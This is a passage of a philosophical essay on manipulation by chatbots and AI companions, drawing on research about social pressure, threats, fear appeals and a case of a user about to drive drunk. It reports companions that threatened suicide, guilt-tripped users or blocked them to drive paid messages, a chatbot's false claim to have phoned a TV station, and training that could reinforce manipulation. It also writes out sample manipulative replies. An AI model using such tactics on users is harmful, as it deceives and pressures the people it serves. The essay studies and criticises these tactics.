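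A chatbot can also fail a user with delusions by giving in to them. Some machine-learning researchers use "gaslighting" to mean a user telling a model that its correct answer is wrong, which is the reverse of the cases above. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to three reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* and found that accuracy fell by 25–29% on average. In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), which used questions about videos, false denials reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy only from 67% to 61%, but reduced Qwen3-VL's from 66% to 24%. Neither study involved people with delusions, but a model that abandons a correct answer after one denial seems unlikely to keep disagreeing with a frightened user who insists that a delusion is true.

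A chatbot is right to keep disagreeing with a user's belief only if the belief really is a delusion, and it often can't tell. Paula would have sounded deluded if she had told a chatbot about the dimming lamps and the footsteps in a supposedly empty attic. A reply telling her that she was imagining things would have helped her husband, Gregory, convince her that she was losing her mind. A better reply would ask whether anyone else had noticed the lights and suggest that a friend sit with her the next time he went out.

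## Social pressure and threats to withdraw

Unlike gaslighting, nagging and sulking may work without changing what the target believes, because they work mainly by making it unpleasant to refuse. The unpleasantness comes from the target's friends in peer pressure, from her opinion of herself in belittling, from repetition in nagging, and from the speaker in a threat to withdraw.

### The doctor's displeasure

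If a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset his doctor, her displeasure is too mild a penalty to count as coercion. But Faden, Beauchamp and King write, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that her role and authority put him under "a heavy measure of control". The same displeasure from a stranger in the waiting room would hardly affect him. The strength of the pressure depends partly on what the target stands to lose, and a patient can lose a lot if his doctor becomes unfriendly.

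Small changes would move the case along Feinberg's spectrum of force. If the doctor explained that two of her patients had strokes after refusing the drug, she would be giving him a reason to take it. If she were the only doctor on an island and said she would stop treating his children, he could not reasonably refuse, and that would be coercion. Her being upset is something he can bear, and it tells him little about the drug. (It may tell him something, since doctors seldom get upset about a drug that doesn't matter.)

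### Giving in to keep a friend

Noggle claims that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, but a patient may take a drug under pressure from his doctor because he sensibly values her goodwill. Suppose she puts the same pressure on a second patient, who decides that the drug isn't worth its side effects but takes it anyway because he can't face an awkward conversation. The doctor has treated them identically, but on Noggle's view she has manipulated only the second. A defender could accept this and add that she tried to manipulate both. But she may not have cared whether they gave in out of weakness or good sense, as long as they took the drug.

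Threats between friends raise the same difficulty. Suppose Petra's friend Dan says he'll be in a mood all week if she goes to her sister's. She can visit her sister any weekend, and she enjoys Dan's company when he isn't sulking, so she stays. That may be a reasonable decision, but many people would still call Dan manipulative. Noggle could reply that Petra has made some other mistake, such as forgetting that Dan will sulk again next time if it works now. Often that would be true, but she might have considered this and decided that his company was worth it.

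Pressure can also protect someone from weakness of will. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry doesn't specify the tactic, so suppose he threatens to end their friendship. If the threat works, Tonya does what she thinks best. Noggle would then have to say that Irving did not manipulate her, or find a mistake she made in listening to him. The entry suggests that Irving's tactic may be justified but still pro tanto wrong, because it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

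Weakness of will therefore seems to be a common result of pressure and a good explanation of why nagging works, but a poor test of whether pressure is manipulative. Dan's behavior is objectionable because he exploits Petra's fondness for him by creating an unwelcome consequence that has nothing to do with whether she should see her sister. This is close to Rudinow's idea of playing on a supposed weakness, though fondness for a friend isn't much of a weakness.

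### When the cost comes from someone else

The pressure clause of the three-part definition covers only what Kenton and colleagues call "a cost from the agent". Nagging meets this condition, as threats do, because each message uses up a little of Petra's patience and the messages stop when she agrees. A false report that her friends would disapprove of the visit falls under the trickery clause, but a true one falls under neither clause unless it leaves her with some other faulty mental state.

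Sometimes this is the right result. Petra would probably want to be told, "Your friends have booked the table for eight, and they'll be annoyed if you leave at half past." The result is less clearly right when an app searches everything she has told it about her friends, picks the one who would mind, and mentions that friend just as Petra is putting on her coat. If Petra then thinks of nothing else, her attention is faulty and the definition can count the message as trickery. If she gives her friend's opinion exactly the weight it deserves, only the definition's vague clause about bypassing deliberation seems to apply.

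If the pressure clause included bad consequences from anyone, it would wrongly cover a warning that Petra's boss will be angry if she misses a meeting. A narrower change would be to include only bad consequences that the agent arranges. If the app had access to Petra's messages and told her friends about the visit to annoy them, it would have partly caused their disapproval. This change would still leave out cases where the app only chooses when to say something, such as the late reminder about the dog, which Gorin's definition handled better.

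In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, again including Kenton and Everitt, define manipulation without mentioning a cost. Roughly, an AI system's output is manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to make their decisions worse or less their own. A true statement about Petra's friends could qualify if it exploited her readiness to follow a group. It is hard to tell when it does, since following one's friends is often a sensible shortcut.

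They also object to the term "peer pressure", because an AI system cannot belong to anyone's peer group. They prefer "social conformity pressure", which includes suggesting that a person's social circle would disapprove, claiming that most of society would, and stating what most people do in the same situation. Statements about what most people do are often harmless. "Most people take this tablet with food", for example, is useful advice.

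### Belittling and nagging

When the app writes "You never could say no to anyone, could you?", it gives Petra a reason to stay at home that has nothing to do with the evening. If she goes, she may feel she has proved the app right. In Noggle's version of the tactic, the manipulator also offers relief from the bad feeling, which the DeepMind list leaves out. The app might do this by adding, "Stay in, and for once you'll have made your own decision."

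It is hard to say whether this penalty comes from the agent, because the app causes the hurt but Petra is the one who will think less of herself if she goes. The trickery account is clearer here. Petra may agree to too many things, but visiting a sister she wants to see isn't an example of that, so the message leads her to treat an ordinary choice as evidence of a defect. A friend with the same worry might say, "You've agreed to three things this week that you didn't want to do. Do you want to do this one?" Petra can answer yes and go.

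A speaker can belittle someone while also giving them good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who tells a client about the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Citing the evidence is rational persuasion and the shaming is manipulation, even if both get the client to exercise. Shaming is also common in web design, where "confirmshaming" means wording a choice so that declining sounds like a failing. For example, the button for refusing a newsletter might read "No thanks, I don't care about my health."

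An app can nag someone without insulting or lying to them. One reminder about the writing course may be useful to Petra, because people forget things. By the tenth, she already knows what the app can tell her about the course, and the only new reason to buy it is to stop the reminders. A setting that turned off the reminders would remove that reason without hiding any information about the course.

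### Do people conform to chatbots?

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. People may want the group to accept them and fear rejection (normative influence), or they may think the group is probably right (informational influence). Only normative influence involves the kind of penalty for disagreeing that is relevant to the pressure account.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people heard a group agree on a wrong answer before giving their own. Researchers have since run several versions with robots, and the 2025 paper *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* reviews three of them. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity, Salomons and colleagues found some conformity using a different design, and Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to the robots while adults tended to resist.

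Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Of their 165 participants, a control group answered without outside influence. Another group answered on a video call with six actors, who unanimously gave answers that most of the control group would have rejected. The rest heard similar answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but was actually a human assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. For some participants the recordings gave only an answer, and for others they added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

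On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. One AI that gave reasons thus had nearly as much influence as six people. But someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument may have been persuaded rather than pressured, so the AI that gave only answers is the better test of social pressure, and it had less influence.

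Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people from Britain and the US into group chats with three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant while two agreed. In the third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. Participants discussed one factual question and one about values, and reported their opinion and their confidence before and after each of four rounds.

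On factual questions, three opposing agents changed participants' opinions fastest and furthest. The shift was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when the agents changed sides gradually. Opinions about values moved less, and the differences between conditions were less consistent. Participants seem to have treated agreement among the agents as evidence. If they had mainly wanted the agents' approval, there is no obvious reason why they would have resisted more on values than on facts.

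The agents' agreement was poor evidence because all three were copies of one model, and the researchers had decided in advance which side each would take. A participant who took them for three independent opinions had a false belief, so staged agreement of this kind can be manipulation even if it puts no pressure on anyone. Some participants became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, concluded that the agents were coordinating against them, and became more attached to their original view.

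There is also some evidence that people feel social pressure from AI agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with either one agent or several. Those who talked to several reported more social pressure and moved further toward the agents' position. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people's wish to belong had a weaker effect with robots than with humans, though the effect was stronger when the robots looked or behaved more like people. In one study it cites, several chatbot personas that shared participants' identities made the participants more willing to donate.

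An agent that passes for a human may therefore have more influence than one that is obviously a machine. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people who had interacted with a mixed group of humans and AI agents looked back at nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, and more willing to adopt wording close to the group norm. The effect of the group norm grew with the share of AI agents in the group. El-Sayed and colleagues may be right that an AI system cannot be a peer, but it could still exert peer pressure if people mistook it for one. For example, an app could pressure Petra by inventing three fellow users who all thought she should stay at home.

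Participants in these experiments dealt with strangers or with machines they had just met. None of them risked losing a friend by disagreeing, so we can learn little from the experiments about companion apps, whose users may care a great deal about what the chatbot thinks of them.

### Companions that threatened, sulked and begged

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. All the relationships began when the participants were between 18 and 25. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats. The participants used systems including Replika and Character.AI, as well as general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

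The most serious threat came from a companion on Character.AI. Another user had based him on a book character with a mental illness. The participant, a 21-year-old woman, didn't know the book, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he told her "You look like an idiot", and when she planned to wear a dress to a party, he said it looked bad and she should change. When she tried to end the relationship, he replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She told the researchers that this had scared her a lot, even though he wasn't a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

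Susan Forward, the clinical social worker who popularized the term "emotional blackmail", distinguishes threats to hurt the other person from threats to hurt oneself. A human partner's threat of suicide can come close to coercion, because few people could leave if they thought their partner might die. It can also be a sincere sign of despair, in which case the person needs urgent help, though not necessarily a partner who stays. When the character made its threat, nobody was in danger. She knew this, but the threat still frightened her because she reacted to the words much as she would have if a person had written them. Martin reacted to Quinn's pleas in the same way. Because the relationship did end, the threat may have been only an attempt at manipulation under the three-part definition.

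Other companions made smaller demands over and over. One woman said hers kept asking whether she really loved him, and wouldn't believe her no matter how often she swore she did. When a man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it wondered in its reply whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend's city when her companion sent notifications to her phone, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Several participants also said their companions ended each turn with a question. Friends ask questions too, and the pressure is mild, but when every turn ends with one, the user has to break off the conversation every time.

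When a 23-year-old woman argued with her AI companion on the app BIMOBIMO, it would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. She said the arguments quickly used up her daily free messages, after which she had to pay the company for more.

Chen and Hiniker coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. The definition does not require a false belief, despite the word "deceptive". It would cover the woman who paid to make up with her companion, whether or not she thought he was really angry. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a breakup gracefully and match the level of intimacy the user shows instead of always trying to raise it.

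The study can show that these things happen, but not how often. It had few participants, some had already posted about their experiences online, and they chose which parts of their chats to share. Only one of them reported a suicide threat. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) also describes 16 young adults and appears to draw on the same interviews, so it probably isn't independent evidence. It reports that relationships often ended when the companion lost its continuity or came to feel inadequate, and that some users later went back. Six of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had ended, so whatever the companions did to keep users did not always work.

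### Threats and limits

El-Sayed and colleagues describe a threat as expressing an intention to cause harm, loss or punishment, or to withhold benefits. Their example is an AI system that ends an interaction because people have not met its requirements. This seems to cover both Petra's app, which threatens to stop talking, and some of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic decided in 2025 to let end abusive conversations. A chatbot that writes "I'll end this conversation if you keep insulting me" fits the description, but most people would say it was setting a limit.

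It helps to ask what the withdrawal would achieve if the other person did not give in. If the user keeps insulting the chatbot and it ends the conversation, the insults stop. If Petra drives to her sister's and the app ignores her the next day, that only punishes her and makes the next threat more believable. The app is also trying to control how Petra spends her evening, whereas the chatbot's condition is about how the user behaves in their conversation.

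A limit does not have to protect anyone's feelings. A library can ask someone to leave for tearing up books, and a company can decide that its chatbot will not take part in abuse before it knows whether abuse can hurt the chatbot. Warning a user that the conversation is about to end does not turn the limit into a threat. It gives the user a chance to change the subject, which is fairer than ending the conversation without notice.

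A supposed limit can be a way of applying pressure. The companion on BIMOBIMO came back after an argument when his user had made enough effort, and that effort cost her money, although his withdrawal might have looked like the kind of break people sometimes need. The size of the loss matters too, as it did with the doctor. Someone who opened a chatbot five minutes ago loses little when it ends the conversation, but someone who has confided in the same companion for two years might do almost anything to get it back, so even a fair rule puts her under more pressure. The company could reduce that pressure by letting her start a new conversation with her history intact.

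A withdrawal that does not depend on Petra's choice puts no pressure on her to stay home. If the app truthfully told her it would be offline tomorrow for maintenance, she would lose the same conversation it threatens to withhold, but staying home would not save it.

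## Fear and the protection of a person from danger

A threat creates a bad consequence, whereas a warning describes a danger that exists anyway. If Petra's road is icy, it will stay icy whether or not the app mentions it. Fear can therefore be the right response to a message. Kenton and colleagues chose fear as their example of a tactic that might not be manipulation when the human's plan is dangerous.

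### When frightening someone is a warning

The ideals that Noggle's trickery account sets for beliefs, emotions and attention suggest three tests for a frightening message. Its claims should be true, the fear it causes should be proportionate to the danger, and the danger should be relevant to the person's choice. On a dry evening, "People die on it, you know" passes the first test but fails the second, since people die on most roads. A true story about a plane crash would fail the third, because Petra is going by car.

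A message can pass all three tests and still frighten her badly. If freezing rain is falling and her tyres are worn, she should be frightened, and a soothing message would leave her too calm.

Public health agencies have long used fear. Clinical Correlations' *Ethical Considerations on the Use of Fear in Public Health Campaigns* describes Malaysian cigarette packets with photographs of neck and lung tumours, and Australian advertisements against drunk driving that show the aftermath of car crashes. Holland and the English-speaking provinces of Canada have preferred humour and messages about what people stand to gain. Supporters of each approach claim that research favours theirs.

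*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) discusses the US Food and Drug Administration's plan to put vivid images of the harms of smoking on cigarette packets. A photograph of a tumour accurately shows what smoking can do, and it is clearly relevant to someone deciding whether to smoke. Whether the fear it causes is proportionate is harder to judge, because the photograph shows how bad a tumour is but not how likely. A smoker who concludes that she will certainly get one is too afraid. But another smoker may know the statistics and rarely think about them, and the photograph may bring her fear closer to what the danger warrants. Noggle's vivid description of starving children works in the same way. This would explain why such images need not be manipulative even when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, they tell people nothing new.

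Critics object to the way images persuade, even when the images are accurate. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Tobacco Labeling and the Ethics of Persuasion* (2012) argues that a government seems to go against the principles of democratic discourse when it persuades people with such images, whether through fear, love or disgust. It cites research finding that people process images faster than words and often act on the resulting emotion before they have reasoned about it. It also quotes the film-maker Errol Morris, who reportedly said that photographs "stop us from thinking". But a smoker sees the packet every time she takes out a cigarette and has plenty of time between cigarettes to think about the picture, even if it may stop her from thinking for a few seconds at the shop counter.

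Kenton and colleagues cite Blumenthal-Barby as arguing that these images bypass rational decision-making, which differs slightly from her own view. She distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, often without the person's awareness, from influence that counters reason by working on emotions or desires, which people usually notice. She writes that the images use smokers' psychology "in an obvious way", whereas patients don't notice when a surgeon chooses to quote survival rates instead of death rates. If she is right, the images are not manipulation on the view that manipulation must be hidden. She would rather not call everything between reason and coercion "manipulation", because a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture would then be manipulating her students.

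An exaggerated risk is easier to classify. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* imagines a campaign that persuades male smokers to throw away their cigarettes, "convinced of the appalling certainty of impotence". Smoking does not make impotence certain, so their belief is false and their fear is too strong. On the trickery account, the campaign has manipulated them, even though it led them to do something sensible.

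The article contrasts this with a campaign that merely undoes the effects of tobacco advertising. Nobody could object to such a campaign on grounds of autonomy. It then considers a defence of the impotence campaign, which is that advertisers had already manipulated these men, so the campaign leaves them no more manipulated than before and their better health can decide the matter. But this defence covers only how manipulated the smokers end up. It leaves out that a health agency, as well as a tobacco company, has now misled them. A man who later finds out that the agency exaggerated about impotence may also stop believing what it says about cancer.

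### Two defences that are easy to confuse

Someone could defend the app by arguing either that it did not manipulate Petra or that it was right to manipulate her. These defences are easiest to tell apart when the app lies to her about a real danger.

Suppose the road is icy, but the app falsely tells Petra that a bridge on her route has collapsed. She is in danger, she is about as frightened as she should be, and she is safer at home. But the lie has made her afraid of the wrong thing, so the app has manipulated her. The only possible defense is that the manipulation was justified. A lie told to protect someone is still manipulation, as it was when a chatbot tried to calm a man with a delusion by falsely claiming to have telephoned a television station.

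An accurate forecast would also need no excuse afterwards, whereas if the app had invented a collapsed bridge, Petra could fairly ask why it didn't just tell her about the ice.

### Is manipulation always wrong?

The claim that the app was right to manipulate Petra makes sense only if manipulation isn't wrong by definition. This is another reason to accept Allen Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Wood's objection still allows some definitions that help explain the word's bad reputation. A definition can mention deception, for example, which we already have reasons to object to. We can then say that the message about the bridge was deceptive and ask separately whether the ice justified the deception.

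The strictest view, which few philosophers accept, is that manipulation is always wrong, much as Kant held that lying is always wrong. On this view, Irving may not manipulate Tonya, the captured terrorist, even to stop her bomb from going off.

If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the lives Irving saves can outweigh the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that Tonya's evil purpose might also count in Irving's favour. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, manipulating Tonya may not be wrong at all in this emergency.

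The case in which Tonya is tempted to go back to an abusive partner is more useful for choosing between these views than the one in which she is a terrorist, because few people care how a terrorist is made to feel. Here she has done nothing wrong, and if Irving is her friend, she has reason to expect honesty from him. He may therefore owe her an explanation later even if he was right to manipulate her, whereas a footballer who pretends to go left and then goes right doesn't owe the defender anything.

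These differences support Marcia Baron's combination of the two views. Manipulation seems not to be wrong at all in some settings, including games, but manipulation that protects a friend from danger seems wrong to some extent, even when the danger outweighs the wrong.

### What is wrong with manipulating people for their own good

Well-meant manipulation is a useful test for explanations of why manipulation is wrong, because the usual explanation, that it harms the target, may not apply. The next most obvious explanation is that it undermines autonomy, but Irving seems to support Tonya's autonomy when he keeps her to her own decision to leave. A defender of this explanation could answer that Irving does nothing wrong, or that he undermines Tonya's autonomy for the moment but increases it overall. The second answer would explain why his act is both objectionable and justified.

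Blumenthal-Barby gives a medical example with the same structure. A patient who is competent to decide hesitates to take a psychiatric drug, and his doctor knows that without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. The doctor describes the drug's risks between two descriptions of its benefits, so that he will pay less attention to the risks. He would probably object if he knew. Blumenthal-Barby thinks someone who cares about autonomy could still justify this, because it protects his ability to choose later. Others would reply that a competent person is entitled to make his own choice now, even if it leaves him unable to make later ones.

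Massimo Renzo objects that a manipulator uses the target's own power to reason for the manipulator's ends. He thinks this objection applies even when the manipulator only wants the target to get what she wants. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes, "I am still imposing my end on you." The manipulator has made the target's success his own goal, and has not left her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. When the app invents the collapsed bridge, it decides for Petra that avoiding the ice matters more than seeing her sister.

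In LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), Jonathan Parry makes a similar point about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. He argues that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they have a right to control the use of their bodies and property. A stranger who mows your lawn without asking has overstepped, even if the grass was too long. On Parry's view, someone who improves your life without permission may have overstepped in a similar way.

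Cass Sunstein's chapter *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) objects to manipulation on two grounds. The Kantian objection is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection, a practical one about how well people's lives go, is that manipulation replaces the affected person's choice with that of an outsider who probably knows less about her situation. This second objection applies even if no one values autonomy for its own sake. Its strength varies, since an outsider sometimes knows more. But if the app has seen a forecast that Petra hasn't, it can tell her the forecast instead of manipulating her.

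There is a risk of treating people as victims just because they choose badly. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sarah Skwire objects that they seem to infer this from purchases they consider irrational, and that their approach shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. The same risk arises with smoking because, as Blumenthal-Barby notes, most smokers have a lower socio-economic status. A woman who has seen the pictures, thought about them and gone on smoking may be making a mistake, but that doesn't show that a tobacco company manipulated her, or that a health agency would be justified in manipulating her in response.

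Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation has no special wrong of its own and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The lie about the bridge might infringe a right not to be deceived. It is less clear which right Janice's father infringes when he makes her feel guilty about her holiday in Brazil, and Gibert needs to identify one in every wrongful case without inventing rights for the purpose. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, also questions her examples of harmless manipulation, which come from negotiation, legal advocacy and games, where people already disagree about which tactics are acceptable. It argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, which is close to asking whether the app's behaviour needs an excuse at all.

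Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This makes protective manipulation fairly easy to justify, since a small mistake can prevent a much worse one. But people who discover that a friend has manipulated them often feel violated, and it is not obvious that the badness of a mistake explains that feeling.

Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, so on his view someone who coaxes a drunk friend into a taxi with a joke and a compliment needs no special justification. That seems right about coaxing, but it doesn't show that lying to the friend would be equally innocent. Cohen's view allows for the difference because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees.

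Blumenthal-Barby thinks we should look at the relationship as well as the method. She describes two doctors who each show a patient the same vivid video of what may happen without surgery. The first thinks the video is the best way to help the patient appreciate the consequences. The second thinks the patient is an idiot who can't follow an explanation but will respond to fear. The patient senses the difference, and the second doctor damages the relationship. She also says she might not mind if her husband charmed her into taking out the garbage, but might well mind if her physician charmed her into taking a drug.

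She applies the same approach to the cigarette packets. The agency's job is to protect public health, it can't discuss the matter with every smoker, and it is competing with advertisers who don't rely on argument either. She guesses that most people would accept the images if asked. But some would not, and others might see the images as scare tactics by an overbearing agency, so she recommends testing the public's reaction first. A chatbot's developer could also test the public's reaction, but would have to ask about particular methods, since people who want a chatbot to speak up about danger may not want it to lie.

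### A user who plans to drive home after drinking

Suppose a user called Owen is at his friend Jack's house. He types, "Five beers and a couple of whiskies, but I feel fine. Driving home in a minute." The table gives five replies a chatbot could send.

| Reply | Message to Owen | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest warning | "Please don't drive. Alcohol slows your reactions and makes it harder to notice that they've slowed, so feeling fine doesn't tell you much. You could kill someone. Can you stay at Jack's, or shall we find you a taxi?" | No |
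| Fitting appeal to guilt | "The other people on that road haven't agreed to take this risk. If you hurt one of them, it will be because you chose to drive." | No |
| Exaggerated fear | "If you start that car, you will kill a child tonight. It's a certainty." | Yes, by trickery |
| Lie about his competence | "I've been timing your replies, and your reactions are four times slower than usual. You couldn't steer out of Jack's drive." | Yes, by trickery |
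| Threat to stop talking | "If you drive, I'll never speak to you again." | Yes, on the pressure account |

The honest warning may frighten Owen more than the threat does, but it is still a warning, because he really could kill someone and it gives him a reason to distrust his feeling that he is fine. He can answer it, for example by saying that he meant to drive tomorrow.

Noggle says that inducing guilt about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative, and the chatbot's appeal to guilt is the kind of case he has in mind. Driving drunk puts other people at risk without their agreement, so Owen should feel bad about choosing to do it. The guilt would no longer be fitting if he took a taxi and the chatbot still reproached him the next morning.

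The exaggerated message is based on a real risk, since Owen might kill a child. The word "certainty" makes the message false and may also make it less effective. If Owen has driven home drunk before without an accident, he has evidence against the claim, and he may dismiss the real risk along with it.

The lie about his reactions is harder to classify because its conclusion, that Owen is not fit to drive, is true. It isn't gaslighting as long as it only makes him doubt his driving, since that doubt matches how unreliable he is. But the chatbot hasn't timed anything, so if the lie works, Owen does what he has reason to do for the wrong reason, which is one of the two ways Renzo thinks manipulation interferes with people's reasons. Owen may also go on believing that the chatbot can time his replies, and next week, after three beers, he may ask it to do so and tell him whether he can drive.

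If the chatbot means the threat, it doesn't mislead Owen. Barnhill might call it intimidation, since the chatbot openly states what he would lose. Either way, the loss has nothing to do with whether he is fit to drive. If Owen asked for the quickest route home and the chatbot refused to help, that would be a limit rather than a threat, because refusing would keep the chatbot from taking part in something dangerous. The threat is also a bad way to protect him. If Owen ignored it and then felt sick at the wheel, a chatbot that kept its word wouldn't be there to tell him to pull over.

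### Does the danger justify manipulating Owen?

If the presumption against manipulation is cancelled when Owen endangers other people's lives, the chatbot may use whichever reply is most likely to work. If manipulation is still pro tanto wrong, the chatbot has to look for an honest method first. The second view seems better here because Owen, though about to do something seriously wrong, relies on the chatbot for accurate information and has not given up his claim to it by drinking.

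Some arguments against paternalism are weaker in Owen's case than in Petra's. If she insists on driving on ice, she mainly risks her own life, though her car could also skid into other people. Owen has no right to decide how much risk strangers will bear, so the chatbot could stop him for their sake without imposing an end on him for his own good. Parry's right to control one's own good belongs to competent people, and Owen may be less competent to decide whether to drive while he is drunk. These points give the chatbot a stronger reason to keep him out of the car, but its false messages are still false.

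Irving has already tried giving reasons, but the chatbot has only just heard of Owen's plan and has several honest options before he reaches the door. It can look up taxis, suggest that he hand his keys to Jack, ask whether he could sleep on the sofa, or encourage him to ring someone at home. These may help more than a stronger argument, because Owen may be driving only to get home. If they all fail, the chatbot would still need some reason to think a lie would work.

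Choosing which truths to mention can also be manipulative. Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who argues with Bob using only accurate and relevant reasons for something she believes is true, but deliberately leaves out facts she thinks would mislead him. Breakey still considers this manipulation. Suppose the chatbot knows that most drives like Owen's end without an accident. It seems unreasonable to require it to volunteer this when he is about to drive, especially as he probably knows it already. But if he asks how likely an accident is, it should not pretend that one is certain. It can tell him that he will probably get home, and that this isn't good enough when being wrong could kill someone.

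The chatbot can't be sure what the message means, because it has only a few typed words. Owen might be joking, writing dialogue for a story, or planning to leave the next morning. Someone else might type the same message because a man at the party keeps following her and she is desperate to get away. An honest warning gives her a chance to explain this, and the chatbot can then help her leave safely. If the chatbot instead convinces her that she will certainly kill a child, she may stay in the house with the man. Sunstein's welfarist objection applies here, because the chatbot would have taken over her decision without knowing the most important fact.

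Honest advice can do harm for the same reason. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. But someone who knows the reasons for advice is more likely to notice when those reasons don't apply to her.

El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly accept persuasion, for example from weight-loss programmes and educational coaches. Owen might similarly consent in advance by telling the chatbot while sober, "If I ever say I'm driving home after drinking, do whatever it takes to stop me." This gives him some control over how others may act for his good, which Parry thinks we have a right to.

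Owen's permission is clearer for methods he might well want the chatbot to use, such as being blunt, continuing to argue after he has told it to stop, or messaging his sister. Permission to lie is less useful because, if he remembers giving it, he has a reason to doubt every alarming thing the chatbot says, including the things that are true. Owen's consent also can't settle what the chatbot may do to other users who never gave theirs.

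**A policy for millions of people.** Irving decides what to do with one prisoner, but a chatbot that lies to Owen will probably also lie to everyone who sends it a similar message. Suppose a million people a year send one, and that honest warnings stop 60% of them from driving while exaggerated ones stop 65%. (All the figures here are invented.) Exaggeration would then stop 50,000 more people. But if users learned that the chatbot exaggerates, and the share who listened fell to 50%, it would stop 100,000 fewer people than honest warnings would have. Even if we count only the people stopped from driving, the lie is worth telling only if distrust lowers the share who listen by less than five percentage points. That count also leaves out how distrust would affect the chatbot's warnings about gas leaks or chest pain.

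Developers also cannot rely on someone noticing when the policy goes wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that humans do not review most of the vast number of conversations people have with these systems, and argue for a precautionary approach partly for this reason. A lie may well be justified when every honest approach has failed, the facts are certain and the lie would save a life. But a chatbot that lies whenever it judges that these conditions are met will also lie in many cases where it is mistaken, so developers have good reason to train it to keep to honest warnings, however blunt or persistent.

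### Why flag manipulation that helps people?

Kenton and colleagues attribute their wish to catch even beneficial cases to a safety or security mindset. Their reasoning is easier to see when the agent's objective differs from its user's interests. Suppose Petra's app, which benefits from long conversations, mentions road deaths during an icy week, and she and many other users stay at home and chat. They are safer, but training may reinforce the tactic because the conversations were long, and the app may go on frightening people after the ice melts. A monitor that ignored every case in which the user benefited would have missed the tactic being learned during the icy week, when this was easiest to see.

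Such a monitor would also have to classify cases as beneficial before anyone had looked at them. That would require the facts a reviewer needs to find out: whether the road was icy, whether Owen was drunk, and whether an honest message would have worked as well. Flagging the lie about Owen's reactions would let the developer notice that the chatbot claims to measure sobriety, and correct the chatbot before someone relies on that claim to drive.

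## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Suppose the company behind Petra's app never decided how the app should answer a goodbye. Instead, it wrote a program that tries thousands of replies and keeps the ones that lead to the longest conversations. After a month, the app answers many goodbyes with "But go, if she matters more to you." Nobody at the company wrote or chose that reply, and the program does not understand guilt. Yet the reply affects Petra just as it would if an employee had written it to manipulate her.

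Many definitions of manipulation, including those of Susser and colleagues, Renzo, and Noggle in 1996, require an intention and so would exclude this case. Noggle describes a similar program in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and thinks we would call its influence manipulation if a human had deliberately chosen it.

### People who manipulate without meaning to

Even between people, manipulation may require less intention than these definitions suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it, even if you aren't aware of having that aim. If a man wants his wife to skip a party and says whatever comes to mind until she agrees, he may have manipulated her without planning to make her feel guilty.

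Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but Manne tells the story so that the presents naturally seem like a manipulative attempt to do so. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention could deny that Joan is manipulative. But Noggle thinks it would be odd for a theory to imply that small children, who may be too young for complicated intentions, can't act manipulatively.

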